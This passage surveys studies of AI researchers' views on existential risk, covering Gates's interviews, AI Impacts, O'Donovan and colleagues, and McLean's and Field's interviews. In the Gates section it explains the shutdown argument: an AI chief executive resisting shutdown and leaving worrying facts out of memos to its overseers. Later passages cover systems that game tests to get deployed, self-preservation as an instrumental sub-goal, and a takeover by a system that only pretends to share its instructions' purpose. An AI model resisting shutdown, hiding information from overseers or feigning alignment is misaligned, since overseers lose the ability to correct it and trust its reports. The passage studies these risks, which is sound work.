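The danger of humans using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight preference for less work. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. The overall score for misaligned AI could therefore change if respondents' forecasts do.

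In a separate question, respondents could choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

None of this shows that respondents thought a human seizure of power more likely than a misaligned takeover. Someone might think misaligned takeover three times as likely but believe that twenty times as many people already work on it, and so want some of them to switch to human takeover. Several respondents reasoned similarly. One gave higher ratings to whatever seemed most neglected, and another favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand. A third wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they thought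 national security agencies would probably deal with it.

The critic who had called the summit an echo chamber also found the question confusing. He guessed that some attendees had voted to expand everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget, where more for one danger means less for another. A score of −0.14 could then come partly from people who would have spent more on misalignment if the money were new. Several of the memos he had complained about promoted human takeover as a priority. However, disagreements over resources had helped prompt the survey, and the organiser expected that many attendees had thought about the subject beforehand.

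## Interviews inside and outside the safety field

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 to find out what researchers outside the safety field thought of its concerns. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Eighty-three agreed to share anonymised transcripts, which Gates published on the project's website, *Interviews*.

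Most of the interviewees were young academics. Their median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. Only two described their field as the safety of advanced AI. Of the interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

### Two arguments for concern

Gates asked interviewees to judge two arguments. According to the alignment argument, highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous. Gates illustrated it with an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers struggle to turn such wishes into a mathematical objective that a machine can pursue, and they may still struggle as machines improve.

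According to the shutdown argument, such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them. The incentive does not require a survival instinct. The AI chief executive might notice that its plans fail whenever somebody shuts it down. If it needs approval from human overseers who want a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever would worry them.

Gates's team counted 55 people as accepting the alignment argument (58% of the 95 who responded to it) and 55 as accepting the shutdown argument (60% of 91). These counts include anyone who called the argument valid at any point, even if they rejected it at another. Since 58 of the 95 called the alignment argument invalid at some point, at least 18 gave both answers and at most 37 accepted it throughout. By the same calculation, at most 40 of the 91 accepted the shutdown argument throughout. *Interviews* summarizes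 participants as "pretty split", which describes the responses better than either percentage.

People who rejected the alignment argument often expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch it in testing before release. Some thought designers would choose a safer objective, or that alignment didn't have to be perfect. The usual replies to the shutdown argument were that designers would not build in an incentive to avoid shutdown, and that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system.

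Nearly all of these objections depend on developers noticing the fault in time. They are weak when applied to the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's scenario, which do well in tests because good results get them deployed. Another objection was that humans have alignment problems too, so misaligned AI can only be about as bad as misaligned people. That holds if AI systems stay roughly as powerful as people, but the alignment argument concerns systems that become much more powerful.

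Seventeen interviewees said misuse of AI was the bigger problem, and 11 thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that humanity would eventually build AGI, which Gates described loosely as AI that could replace all current human jobs. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later, while 28% gave a very wide range (some gave more than one answer). A researcher who expects AGI in 2150 can accept both arguments and feel no urgency. The 2026 summit attendees' median was much earlier, at 2033.

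### Interviews that changed minds

Gates was also trying to persuade the interviewees. Before asking when AGI would arrive, Gates described the progress since 2012, the money and talent entering the field, and how further progress of this kind might lead to very general systems. The worked examples also made the two arguments easier to accept. Of the 30 people who said AGI would never happen, nine also gave a date for it in the same conversation. Gates's team checked four of these transcripts, and in each the date came after the denial, which suggests that the discussion had changed the person's mind. The team later drafted advice for people who recruit researchers into safety work.

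In July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and got 82 replies. Of those who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said they had done something new at work because of it. Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had moved. Among those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of the rest may have accepted the argument later or just found the conversation interesting.

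*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured this kind of persuasion more directly. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, newcomers' estimates shifted most, which is relevant to Gates's interviews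 because most of the interviewees had never heard of AI alignment.

To avoid frustrating interviewees, Gates tended not to ask about working on alignment if they had rejected the arguments or thought AGI impossible. Gates was also less likely to ask people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed unlikely to have done so. The published shares exclude everyone without an answer, so they overstate how receptive the whole group was.

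| Answer | Share of those who answered | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially interested in alignment research | 13 of 55 (24%) | 13% |
| Changed their mind during the interview | 24 of 58 (41%) | 25% |
| Reported a lasting effect months later | 42 of 82 (51%) | 43% |

The right-hand column gives minimum shares, since it assumes that nobody without an answer would have said yes. The true shares for the top two rows probably lie between the columns. Selective asking does not affect the bottom row in the same way. Gates left 11 people out of the follow-up only because they had already agreed to share their transcripts, and four others did not reply.

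Interest in alignment research was a poor predictor of action. Of the 13 people who were potentially interested, 11 answered the follow-up, and none of those 11 had done anything new at work. The 12 people who had done something new had all either said no to alignment work or given no answer about it.

One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and Gates did not check all of that work, so small differences between groups of interviewees mean little.

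### Larger surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of machine-learning researchers in 2023, with 2,778 participants. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares, who adapted this question for their Harvard audience, report a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

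Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to take part in the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions had respondents assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts.

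The question that produced the 5% median contains no such assumption, so that part of his complaint doesn't apply. His refusal to take part is a bigger problem for the result, because only about one in seven of those invited took part, and if other sceptics declined for the same reason, the estimates are too high.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, also object to AI Impacts' approach. They argue that asking scientists for the probability of a catastrophe treats them as if they could see the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI and related subjects to a large online archive since 2020. About 7.6% replied, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. More than three-quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

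One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%) all came up more often. The team separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and about losing human agency or meaning to automation (1.0%). Some of those answers may also describe paths to existential catastrophe, so 3.4% is a narrow count.

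O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to the safety field's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. An open question is a good way to find out what comes to mind because it doesn't suggest an answer, but it only shows what people worry about most, not how likely they think other dangers are. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily write "misinformation", which is already happening. The 3.4% is therefore compatible with AI Impacts' 5% median and doesn't mean that 97% of AI researchers dismiss existential risk.

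Views about AGI explain some of the variation. About half of the respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and 24% did not. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for around 5% of those who thought it inevitable and 1% of those who did not. The second group was much more likely to complain about hype.

Severin Field looked for another explanation in a 2025 survey of AI experts. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to share sub-goals such as self-preservation. Gates's shutdown argument is based on this idea. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts, which Field took to mean that safety researchers should begin by explaining the basics.

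The connection could also exist because worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Of the 55 Gates interviewees who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had not heard of AI alignment before, though they had just had the argument explained to them.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. This does not measure existential risk either. A researcher might want a slowdown because of unemployment or cyberattacks, or might think a 1% chance of extinction is enough to justify one.

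By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to pace that progress. The signatures don't show how many of their colleagues disagreed.

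### Seventeen safety specialists

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the safety field had made. McLean looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds, but also for people who were easy to track down.

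Seven of them accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI seizes control of the world. Adam Gleave answered the common objection that a mere computer program could not do this. He pointed out that a thousand copies of one able person, working constantly, would outnumber most academic departments, and that the team behind Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably had no more than 100 people.

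Two interviewees rejected the takeover story. One of them, Alex Turner, thought the evidence had moved against it. People once imagined AI as a literal-minded genie that would misread every wish, but a language model asked for a short script usually produces what the user had in mind. Turner thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a human ordered it. Many of Gates's interviewees held a similar view. His argument is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to misunderstand instructions, but a weaker one to the takeover story, in which the system may understand its instructions and only pretend to share their purpose.

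Other interviewees feared different outcomes. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at around 5%. She reasoned that most people's ability to earn something by working limits how poor the average person can become, and that AI could remove that limit by being better at every job. Gillian Hadfield worried about AI systems in banking and law that don't reliably follow social and legal rules. In her scenario, people would stop trusting those institutions, as depositors do in a bank run, and the economy might never recover. Daniel Filan imagined an AI economy in which humans gradually become unnecessary and end up confined to something like a wildlife reserve, perhaps Australia.

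A respondent to the 2020 questionnaire who shared Hadfield's fear would probably have put it under "other scenarios", and the published averages would not have included the reasoning behind it.

Seven of the 17 specialists expressed a belief in takeover, two disagreed, and eight did not take a clear side. McLean did not raise every topic with every person, so the seven are only those who held the view and thought it worth discussing. Actual support could be anywhere from seven (41%) to 15 (88%).

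McLean also approached several people at MIRI, but none was available. Judging by Bensinger's survey, their absence removed much of the pessimistic end of the field from the sample. It also left criticism of MIRI largely unanswered. Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the field relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments, especially those of Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, and some criticised MIRI's research or its secrecy. Evan Hubinger did defend MIRI's early theoretical work, arguing that nobody then had capable general-purpose models to experiment on. If several MIRI researchers had taken part, there would probably have been more support for the takeover scenario and for abstract argument.

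Several of McLean's interviewees, including Hubinger and David Krueger, saw the point at which AI can do AI research as a critical threshold. Krueger later co-wrote *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 of 182 invited researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more doubtful that it would cause explosive growth.

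The figure of 20 out of 25 doesn't represent AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues found many participants through papers and workshops on related subjects, and others through personal recommendations and an alignment training programme. The reasons participants gave are more useful. Seventeen expected AI companies or governments to keep more of the systems that are best at coding and research for internal use. Many argued that releasing such a system would help competitors, or that serving customers would use up computing power needed for research. A start-up founder disagreed, arguing that the companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and investors want to see growing revenue. Someone who thinks secrecy is the main danger can check these arguments against what the companies do, which is impossible with a bare probability.

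Interviewees can also object to the question itself. When McLean asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe, many complained that the question wasn't helpful. They said that someone could spend a career refining the estimate without making the catastrophe any less likely, and that what matters is that the probability isn't zero. A questionnaire can miss this objection, because someone who holds it either skips the question or enters a number that looks like everyone else's.

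The objection goes too far, because the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike isn't zero either, and governments have to decide how much to spend on each danger. Even rough numbers can clarify a view. Belrose put the chance of a takeover at 1% and of permanent inequality at 5%, which helps explain why she favoured open-source AI despite the greater risk of misuse.
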